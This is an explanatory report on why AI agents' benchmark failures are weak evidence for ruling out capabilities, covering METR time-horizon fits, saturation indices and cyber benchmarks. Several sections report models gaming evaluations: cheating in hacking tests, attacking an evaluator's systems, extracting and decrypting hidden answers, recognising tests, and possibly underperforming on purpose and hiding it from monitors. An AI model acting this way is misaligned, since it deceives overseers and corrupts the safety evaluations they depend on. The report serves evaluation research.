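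Faulty tasks matter more as models improve. If five tasks in a suite of 100 are impossible, they account for a tenth of the failures of a model that fails 50 tasks, but half the failures of a model that fails ten. A conclusion that a strong model lacks a capability should therefore rest on particular failures that somebody has read, and not just on the total. METR did this for GPT-5 and found at least seven tasks that the model never completed and where METR was confident that the cause was a real limit on the model's ability.

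### Cheating and leaked answers

Reward hacking is common and raises the score. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests sometimes attempted it. The tests allow hacking only within set limits, and AISI counted any step outside them as cheating, such as searching the internet for a solution or attacking a system that wasn't the target. Rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Cheating didn't consistently increase or decrease with model capability.

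A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. So a faulty task can lead a model to cheat as well as cause a spurious failure.

Asking models whether they cheated doesn't work well. They described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI uses an automated monitor that reads each run's reasoning and actions, and its staff review transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes. Anthropic recently added automated comparison of its models' results. This comparison caught Opus 4.6 using forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel evaluation. People reading transcripts had already found the same problem with Opus 4.5.

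Evaluators who find cheating must decide how to count it. METR normally marks such runs as failures. In its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the time horizon to about 3 hours 48 minutes. Dropping the seven problematic tasks as well would have raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, still far below a 40-hour threshold.

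For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice made far more difference. METR (2026) detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
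| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The model would be below a 40-hour threshold on the first estimate and above it on the other two. A rule-out needs evidence that the model *couldn't* do the work, and a run in which it cheated doesn't provide that, because it may have been able to do the work properly. Marking cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure how often a model does the work properly. Leaving those runs out avoids treating cheating as inability, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

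METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment may well be right, but it doesn't rest on the model's failures in METR's suite. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would be a better remedy. Clearer rules might also help, since METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat.

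Leaked answers raise scores too. Benchmark answers reach the public web through papers, blog posts and code repositories, where an agent with internet access may come across them. A blog post, *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026), quotes Anthropic's account of two cases on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. In both, Opus 4.6 suspected that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and then found and decrypted the answers.

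Training on similar tasks has the same effect as a leak. METR expects, for example, that SWE-bench Verified is quite similar to tasks on which developers train their models directly. A high score then overstates how well the model would do on unfamiliar work, but a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, because it failed despite the practice. The drawback for evaluators is that models pass the benchmark sooner.

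### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail on purpose, and unlike a bad scaffold, this may not show up as a technical fault. METR looked for this in its three-week evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, for example, by using an AI monitor to check 789 runs, including the model's written reasoning where it had access. It found no clear evidence that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that AI review of the reasoning also caught many cases of cheating.

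Reading the reasoning helps only if it reflects what the model is doing. If a developer had penalised a model during training for writing down bad intentions, the model might have learned to leave them out. METR couldn't check this from outside, so it gave OpenAI a checklist of assurances. According to OpenAI's summary, its answers included the following:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities.
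- Training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend expected from the increase in training compute.
- OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
- It knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance.

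The last item covers the problem that Anthropic's kernel task exposed. An outside tester who had seen only the 190-fold result would want to know that the developer had a scaffold that reached 427-fold. The wording changed for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with OpenAI stating that it had shared any such techniques with METR.

The checklist and the monitoring support each other. METR thought that strategically faking results without being detected was probably well beyond current models, so GPT-5 could have done it only if its abilities had jumped suddenly. OpenAI's answers gave METR reasons to think that no such jump had happened. But METR did not independently verify the answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication. METR says that review changed none of its conclusions.

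The monitoring also has limits. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. In an earlier trial, its monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of underperformance. A model that underperformed in three runs would escape notice less than 1% of the time if misses were independent, but they probably aren't, since a model that can hide its intentions in one run can likely do so in the next. AISI also found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, which is another reason for caution. However, underperforming consistently across hundreds of runs, at a believable level, would probably take more planning than a single shortcut, and METR has found that monitoring detects complex reasoning more reliably.

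Testers can't always read a model's reasoning. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, they could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of GPT-5.

Testing a model without its safety training prevents refusals but may make the model less honest. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5 a goal and recorded how often it reported a false value. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives a rate of 3%, or 21% when the instructions strongly stressed the goal. For a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, the rates were 93% and 99%. This suggests that evaluators should check the honesty of the version they test and not assume that it behaves like the released one. However, Apollo wasn't testing whether the models hide abilities, and ordinary capability tests don't give models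 a reason to lie.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can only underperform selectively if it can tell when somebody is testing it, and recent models often can. In one run, GPT-5 correctly named the METR task it was working on, though in others it misidentified the test or the organisation running it. It sometimes changed its approach based on the kind of evaluation it thought it was in. By November 2025, METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be able to recognise METR tasks relatively easily. In 2026, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment.

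None of this shows that the models deliberately did worse. A model that recognises a test might equally try harder, which would make its failures more convincing. But evaluators can no longer assume that it behaves as it would in ordinary use. Anthropic has tried inhibiting Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated during some tests, including biology questions. If a model scored much higher under those conditions, its failures in the ordinary tests would be suspect.

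Good behaviour is also becoming harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse problems. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. Testing before release can't settle this without deep access to the developer's systems. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing developers' internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. METR has also said that it may need stronger elicitation, through fine-tuning, for models closer to dangerous capability levels.

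### What a report should disclose

Two standards to which METR's staff have contributed cover some of the information readers need. As METR (2025) describes them, STREAM concerns what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and so far focuses on chemical and biological weapons, while AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. Before relying on an agent's failures, a reader should be able to find:

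- the version of the model, and whether refusals could have affected its score
- the scaffold and tools, and any better ones the developer knows about
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average or the best result
- the time and token limits, and whether performance was still improving when the agent reached them
- the tasks that testers found to be faulty, and the score without them
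- how testers looked for cheating and leaked answers, and how the score changes if they count cheating differently
- how much of the model's reasoning testers could read, and how well their monitor catches known cases of underperformance
- which assurances the testers couldn't verify, and whether the developer could block publication

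## Turning pass rates into an upper bound

After running the agent and checking for cheating, the evaluator has a pass rate for each task. A rule-out claim needs an upper bound, such as the longest horizon the agent could plausibly have. METR calculates a bound by fitting a curve to the pass rates and then working out how far the curve might move if the suite had contained different tasks.

### The time-horizon curve

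METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, following an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. A March 2026 note from METR, Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the formula:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the same as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The symbols mean the following:

- *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person.
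- *p(t)* is the agent's predicted chance of success on a task of that length.
- *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t/h* is 1, so the chance of success is one half whatever *β* is.
- *β* is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
- *ln* is the natural logarithm, and *e* is its base, about 2.718.

The term (t/h)^β is the odds of failure, meaning the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding, so small examples are easy to solve by hand.

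Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of failure are 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 at one hour and 0.8/0.2 = 4 at 16 hours, so (1/h)^β = 1/4 and (16/h)^β = 4. Dividing the second equation by the first gives 16^β = 16, so β is 1. The first equation then becomes 1/h = 1/4, so the 50% horizon is four hours. On a 40-hour task, the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + 40/4), or about 9%.

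The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate *p* as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80%, this is 4 × 1/4, or one hour, which matches the pass rate at the start of the example.

No curve passes through the pass rates of all 228 tasks, so for each agent METR picks the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. An agent can complete tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the first suite, but Kwa and colleagues report that it succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours.

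### What a run of failures can show

The simplest upper bound doesn't need a curve. Suppose an agent fails all of *n* independent tasks of a certain length, and its true pass rate on such tasks is *p*. The chance of failing all of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%, since any higher pass rate would make such a run of failures even less likely. Solving for *p* gives:

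p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 45% for five tasks and about 9% for 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, so an evaluator who trusted only those five could show, at best, that an agent would complete fewer than about 45% of tasks like them.

A single success weakens the bound considerably:

| Number of tasks | Upper bound if the agent fails all of them | Upper bound if it completes one |
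|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 31 | 9% | 14% |

If having the capability means succeeding at least half the time, five attempts are barely enough to rule it out, and only if the model fails all of them.

Running the same tasks again doesn't lower the bound much. If an agent fails five tasks six times each, putting *n* = 30 into the formula gives a bound of about 10%, but this is wrong because the 30 runs aren't independent. Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the agent either always passed or always failed the task. The figure would be only about 60% if runs were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right success rates. A sixth failure on a task therefore adds little to the first five, and the bound stays much closer to 45% than to 10%.

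The evaluator also has to choose the tasks before seeing the results. According to Cotra, METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, four of them reliably. It never solved the other five. It would be a mistake to apply the formula to those five and conclude that the model's pass rate on long tasks is below 45%, because the model's failure is the only reason for picking them.

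### Why the upper bound gives way first

As models improve, a suite stops providing a useful upper bound while it still provides a reasonable lower one. The four-hour example shows why. Keep the agent's pass rate on one-hour tasks at 80%, and suppose the 16-hour pass rate comes from just five tasks. The fitted horizon then depends on how many of the five the agent completes:

| 16-hour tasks completed | Fitted 50% horizon |
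|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4 hours |
| 2 of 5 | 8.5 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 50 hours |
| 4 of 5 | No finite value |

Going from one success to two on the 16-hour tasks adds 4.5 hours to the estimated horizon, and a third success adds more than 40. With four successes, the agent does as well on 16-hour tasks as on one-hour tasks, so the curve is flat and never falls to 50%. However badly the agent does on the long tasks, its horizon can't fall below an hour, because it completes 80% of the one-hour tasks. Only failures on long tasks limit how high the estimate can go.

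METR's confidence intervals behave the same way. METR calculates them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new dataset at random from the existing one. Each time, it draws task families (some more than once and others not at all), then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons, so 2.5% of them lie above its upper end.

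Suppose that all of an agent's failures on long tasks come from three families out of 80. A random draw of 80 families with replacement misses all three with probability (77/80)^80, or almost 5%. Those draws contain no failures on long tasks, so the fitted horizon can become enormous. Because they make up more than 2.5% of draws, they determine the upper end of the interval. If the failures were spread over ten families, about one draw in 40,000 would miss all ten.

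The upper end of METR's published estimates moves further out as models improve. The first three rows below come from METR's January 2026 release of version 1.1, and the last row is the figure Cotra gave for Opus 4.6 in March.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate | Estimate ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 | 1.8 |
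| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 | 2.3 |

The lower end stays within a factor of about two of the estimate throughout, but for Opus 4.6 the upper end is more than five times the estimate. Adding long tasks can narrow this gap. For Opus 4.5, the upper end was 4.4 times the estimate on METR's first suite, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and 2.3 times the estimate with 31 such tasks.

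### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

METR added Opus 4.6 to its public chart on 20 February 2026, with a horizon of about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its statistical method, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes.

The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty that discourages a fit from taking extreme values. METR's software penalised steep slopes, so every fitted curve was slightly too flat. Strong models pass most of METR's tasks, and a flatter curve through those high pass rates falls to one half at a longer task length. The penalty therefore inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about a fifth and tended to lower those of weak models.

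The correction matters less than the width of the interval. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing one task could have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. According to METR's March note, leaving out the roughly 15% of the suite's tasks that are public cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes most models' estimates by only 5–10%.

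Almost all of that drop comes from a few RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 completed four of them 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 completed the same four 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate rather than a result of contamination, because Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at making things run faster or score higher, which is what RE-Bench tasks require. If so, neither estimate is wrong, because each is a horizon for a different mixture of work.

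These results don't rule out that Opus 4.6 meets the 40-hour threshold. A rule-out depends on the upper end of the interval, which is 66 hours. The central estimate of 12 hours is less than a third of the threshold, but it is less reassuring than it looks. The corrected fit puts the model's 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes *β* about 0.6. With that slope, the predicted chance of success on a 40-hour task is about 33%, which falls short of the threshold, but not by much.

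On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1 of the task suite. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview was at or beyond the limit of what the suite could measure. Because of this limit, version 1.1 can't show that a model's horizon is below 40 hours, whatever number the fit produces. The longer tasks in version 2 should raise the limit.

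### How much depends on the curve

The logistic curve is a convenient assumption, and METR's note tests it against about ten alternatives. In one test, Barry took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This should have raised the model's 50% horizon, but the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

A logistic curve with a normal slope predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the predicted success rate on a one-minute task is 99.9%. Real agents occasionally fail such tasks. Those failures would be extremely unlikely under a steep curve, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to accommodate them, and the flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The estimated horizon of a model that can do a day's work therefore depends partly on how often it fails tasks that take a few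 minutes.

Curves that avoid this problem generally shorten recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and lengthen their 80% horizons, by up to a factor of two. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. This suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

Fithian's flexible curves also use a shared slope, and they predicted held-out results better than the plain shared-slope version on all 12 measures. The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes of human time made the most difference for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so this criticism hardly affects current estimates.

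Evaluators should worry that difficulty may level off again beyond the suite's longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. If 100-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for agents than 12-hour ones, perhaps because long projects consist mostly of more of the same work, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at them almost half the time. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the model would almost never succeed. METR's version 1.1 data fit both possibilities equally well.

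Even without a flat stretch, different curves diverge quickly beyond the data. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute of human task time, which gives it a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Under this model, an agent with a 12-hour half-life would complete 40-hour tasks about 10% of the time, while the logistic curve for Opus 4.6 gives 33%.

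Ord later concluded from new fits that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, but Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such fits can't establish this. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, an agent whose risk of failure is constant throughout each task can produce exactly the same overall curve as one whose risk falls, because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures. For slopes below 1, such as Opus 4.6's, the curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

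Zhao also tested whether the start of a long task is as easy as a short task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. The experiments used artificial tasks, and much of the effect seems to have come from the longer lists of data in the prompts. If real projects behave similarly, an agent would do worse on the first eight hours of a 40-hour task than its record on eight-hour tasks suggests. Using that record to rule out a capability would then err on the safe side, because it would overestimate the agent.

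Horizons at other success rates are even more sensitive to the choice of curve. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. METR's own alternative curves mostly lengthen the 80% horizon. Because these estimates differ so much, a developer shouldn't use an 80% horizon to rule out a capability.

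Attackers who can keep retrying need only a low success rate per attempt. The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 implies a 20% horizon of about 120 hours, but this is almost entirely extrapolation because it is four times the length of the longest task in the suite. METR (2026) points out that its curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit high and low success rates separately. As a result, an agent's 80% horizon can even shrink when the agent improves on very hard tasks.

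Zhao cites an analysis of the same data by Merlet Echavarría, which estimated the horizon for succeeding at a task four times out of four. On average, this horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the runs were independent, the four-hour horizon in the worked example would shrink by a factor of more than five. The smaller reduction again shows that agents tend to either pass a given task every time or fail it every time.

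### Errors in the human times

The curve treats each task's length as exact, but METR estimates in its note that 80% of individual human attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

Random errors like these don't cancel out at the top of the scale. One task that takes ten hours may be rated at 25 hours, and another at four hours. Only the first then counts as one of the suite's longest tasks, so the longest tasks are disproportionately ones whose lengths METR has overestimated. A strong model that completes them gets credit for more hours than it should.

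To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to what it would have been with no error. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. The method is rough, because adding about as much error as the data already contain had effects ranging from no change in the horizon to a 150% increase. A simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as if it took exactly eight, lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

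These corrections all lower the 50% horizon, which would make it easier to rule out the capability. However, Barry did not make ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts, which raises horizons by 28–47%. The two corrections could roughly cancel out. A developer who applied only corrections that lower the estimate would be using only the evidence that favors ruling out the capability.

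ErnestScribbler also tested how errors in human times affect the trend. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a consistent error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every model's horizon by the same number doesn't change the rate of growth. Kwa and colleagues had also been more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks affects all models together.

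There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger testers, which could change the doubling time. Second, changing the tasks matters more than changing their lengths. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's first suite and 131 days on version 1.1. Even if the growth rate were reliable, ruling out a capability would still require a reliable estimate of the particular model's horizon, because the judgment depends on where that model stands relative to a threshold.

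### Which rule-outs hold up

For models up to Opus 4.5, we can still rule out a 40-hour time horizon despite most of these problems. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 12.2 hours. If all the human times were too short by a factor of 2.3, it would rise to about 28 hours. It would reach 41 hours only if we also added the largest correction for failed human attempts. GPT-5's upper end was eight hours and would stay below 30 even with both corrections. These conclusions still assume that the tasks are good proxies and that METR elicited the models well, but they don't depend on the details of the curve.

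The lower bound for Opus 4.6 also stays above two hours after we divide 5.3 hours by 2.3, so the model very probably succeeds at least half the time on software tasks that take people a couple of hours.

If correcting for errors in task length lowered the upper bound by the same 36% as the estimate, the bound would fall from 66 hours to 42, still above the threshold. Also using only private tasks might lower it to about 29 hours, although having fewer long tasks would widen the interval again. So one reasonable analysis might rule out the capability while another doesn't. A developer that chooses between them after seeing the results has the same problem as one that sets its pass mark after seeing the score.

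Adding tasks near the threshold would help more than improving the curve. Suppose an evaluator had 30 independent tasks of about 40 hours each. If an agent completed ten or fewer, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that its true pass rate was below 50%. An agent with a true pass rate of 20% would complete ten or fewer about 97% of the time. An agent with a true pass rate of 33%, as the curve predicts for Opus 4.6, would do so only a little more than half the time, even though it also falls short of the threshold.

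## Recognising saturation and how fast it comes

Failures near a capability threshold support an upper bound only while models still fail. Evaluators therefore need to notice when few failures remain in a suite and have some idea how long its replacement will last. Researchers can measure fairly precisely when a benchmark stops ranking the best models, but this measure doesn't show whether the benchmark can still put an upper bound on those models' capabilities.

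### An index of lost ranking

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated. The paper doesn't use human performance as the ceiling, because models can still differ clearly from each other after they outperform people.

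Their index compares the best model's score, *s₁*, with the fifth-best model's score, *s₅*. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance: SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m). Here *m* is the effective size of the benchmark, the square root of its number of items.
2. Divide the gap by its standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
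3. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

*S* is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when *S* is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92%. The effective size is 20, and the standard error is √((0.0475 + 0.0736)/20), or about 0.078. The gap of three percentage points is 0.39 standard errors, and *S* is about 0.86.

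Now suppose the scores are 33% and 30%. Chance affects scores near the middle of the scale more than scores near the top, so the standard error rises to about 0.147. The same three-point gap is 0.20 standard errors, and *S* is about 0.96. The index is higher for a benchmark on which every model fails two-thirds of the questions than for one that models have nearly solved. Akhtar and colleagues expect this, because they take the best observed score as the ceiling, and they would call the 33% case stagnation.

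If the pass mark for a rule-out is 50%, the benchmark with an index of 0.96 works very well because all five models score well below the mark, while the one with an index of 0.86 can't rule out anything. A low index isn't reassuring either. If the best model scored 80% and the fifth-best 40%, *S* would be close to zero, but the best model would already be past the pass mark.

Using the square root of the number of items is a convention that Akhtar and colleagues adopted so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't have tiny standard errors. If all 400 questions are counted instead, *S* drops from 0.86 to 0.05, even though the gap between 95% and 92% is only 1.7 standard errors, less than the 1.96 that statisticians usually require before calling two scores different. When the team recalculated the index for its whole sample using full item counts, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band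 out of five, although their order hardly changed. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

### What sixty benchmarks have in common

To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, which used 190 benchmarks in total. They kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports, then added widely cited ones from research papers and a few to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. They left out benchmarks with images, unclear scoring or outdated leaderboards. Twenty-three researchers then recorded the properties of the remaining 60.

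Of these, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with at least 0.9. When the team considered all the properties together, age and number of items were the most consistent predictors.

Age has a modest effect. Among benchmarks from the previous two years, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The rise in the average index with age was not statistically significant on its own. The 43% figure may be more useful to a developer, because it means a new benchmark has a fair chance of already being unable to separate the best models.

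The effect of size is partly arithmetic, because the formula for *S* includes the number of items. If the benchmark in the first example had 40,000 questions and the same scores of 95% and 92%, *S* would be 0.23. More items make a ranking more precise, but they don't make a benchmark harder, and setting an upper bound on a model's capability requires hard tasks.

Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age. Several common precautions made no clear difference, including private test sets and open-ended answers in place of multiple choice. However, the sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for any fixed target, even without a leak. Their data fit this but can't prove it.

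### From question sets to agent suites

The sample includes some recent agent benchmarks, but most of the others consist of questions that a model answers in text. The finding about size probably applies best to agent benchmarks, because they are small. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Cybench as 40 hacking exercises from four competitions. On 40 tasks, even a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 85% give an index of about 0.70. Even if all 40 tasks are counted in full, that ten-point gap is only 1.5 standard errors.

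The formula is harder to apply. It assumes that a score is an average over fixed items, but some agent benchmarks count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. An agent gets eight attempts on Anthropic's benchmark of flawed Ethereum contracts and 16 on OpenAI's simulated networks. Akhtar and colleagues say that such scores need their own estimates of uncertainty. The index also needs five models tested under similar conditions. A developer's private suite usually has results only for that developer's own models, often from different scaffolds, so nobody can calculate a meaningful index for the suites that are often used to conclude that a model lacks a capability.

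Experts wrote and checked the tasks in METR's suite, and most of the tasks were private. Despite these protections, version 1.1 was nearly saturated within weeks of its release. Whether an agent suite is saturated seems to depend less on its age than on how far the best models were from completing its longest tasks when it came out.

### Losing the bound before the ranking

Suppose a suite's longest tasks are 20 independent ones that take experts 16 hours each. Model A completes eight of them, and Model B completes the same eight plus nine more. If the two models were equally able, the chance that all nine differences would favour Model B would be (1/2)⁹, or 0.2%. The suite therefore leaves hardly any doubt that Model B is more able than Model A. But Model B completes 17 of the 20 longest tasks (85%), so its 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, and the suite provides little evidence of how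 much longer.

Then Model C completes those 17 tasks and two others. If the two models were equally capable, both differences would favour Model C a quarter of the time, so the suite can't confidently rank Model C above Model B. The suite had already stopped providing an upper bound with Model B, and with Model C it can no longer rank neighbouring models, though it could still show that Model C is better than Model A.

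Real suites degrade less neatly. Version 1.1 of METR's suite may still be able to rank Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, even though their intervals (2.8 to 12.2 hours and 5.3 to 66 hours) overlap. The intervals account for how results might vary with a different set of tasks, but both models did the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison is more precise than the overlap implies. But Cotra wrote in March 2026 that it was "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" in this range. By then METR was having trouble both bounding the best models and ranking those close together.

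METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and recorded its observations in September. It believed the model was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1", an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks whose results a computer can check. METR was less sure about the upper limit of the model's abilities, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

The ranking relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Because a speed contest has no maximum score, it can still show which of two very good models is better, but it doesn't measure how much of a researcher's job the better one could do.

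Evaluators can often see that a bound is weakening before it fails. One sign is that the best models leave few tasks unsolved. When METR released version 1.1, it wrote that even the enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Another sign is that results depend more on how the evaluator analyses them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) attributes this growing sensitivity to saturation and gives the example of a correction to METR's curve-fitting, which affected recent models more than earlier ones. An evaluator can check for this by fitting two or three reasonable curves to each new model's results and seeing whether they disagree more than they did for the last model.

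### A gap that the ceiling hid

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also near the maximum, so the much stronger April version had little room to score higher.

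Near a benchmark's ceiling, a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in scores. Suppose one model's odds of success are five times another's on every task. If the weaker model passes 95% of tasks on an easy benchmark, its odds are 19 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 95 to 1, which is a pass rate of 99%. If the weaker model passes 20% on a hard benchmark, the stronger one passes about 56%. The same difference in ability appears as four percentage points on the easy benchmark and 36 on the hard one. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, four points is fewer than two tasks.

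Harder benchmarks then came out, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which require models to turn known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a single scale, a cyber version of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that scale, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap, but other results also suggest that Mythos Preview was the more capable of the two. In one of AISI's simulated networks, called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it in ten attempts.

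Epoch AI could not settle the other half of Anthropic's claim, that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because no unsaturated public benchmark measured that skill in source code. It looked instead at the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations reported, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

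A benchmark can also be saturated at a score well below 100% if some of its tasks are impossible or have faulty scoring. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, and its makers estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the attack that the benchmark requires. Epoch AI therefore treats 65%, or about 584 flaws, as the maximum. By that measure, a model that scores 60% has solved about 92% of what is probably solvable.

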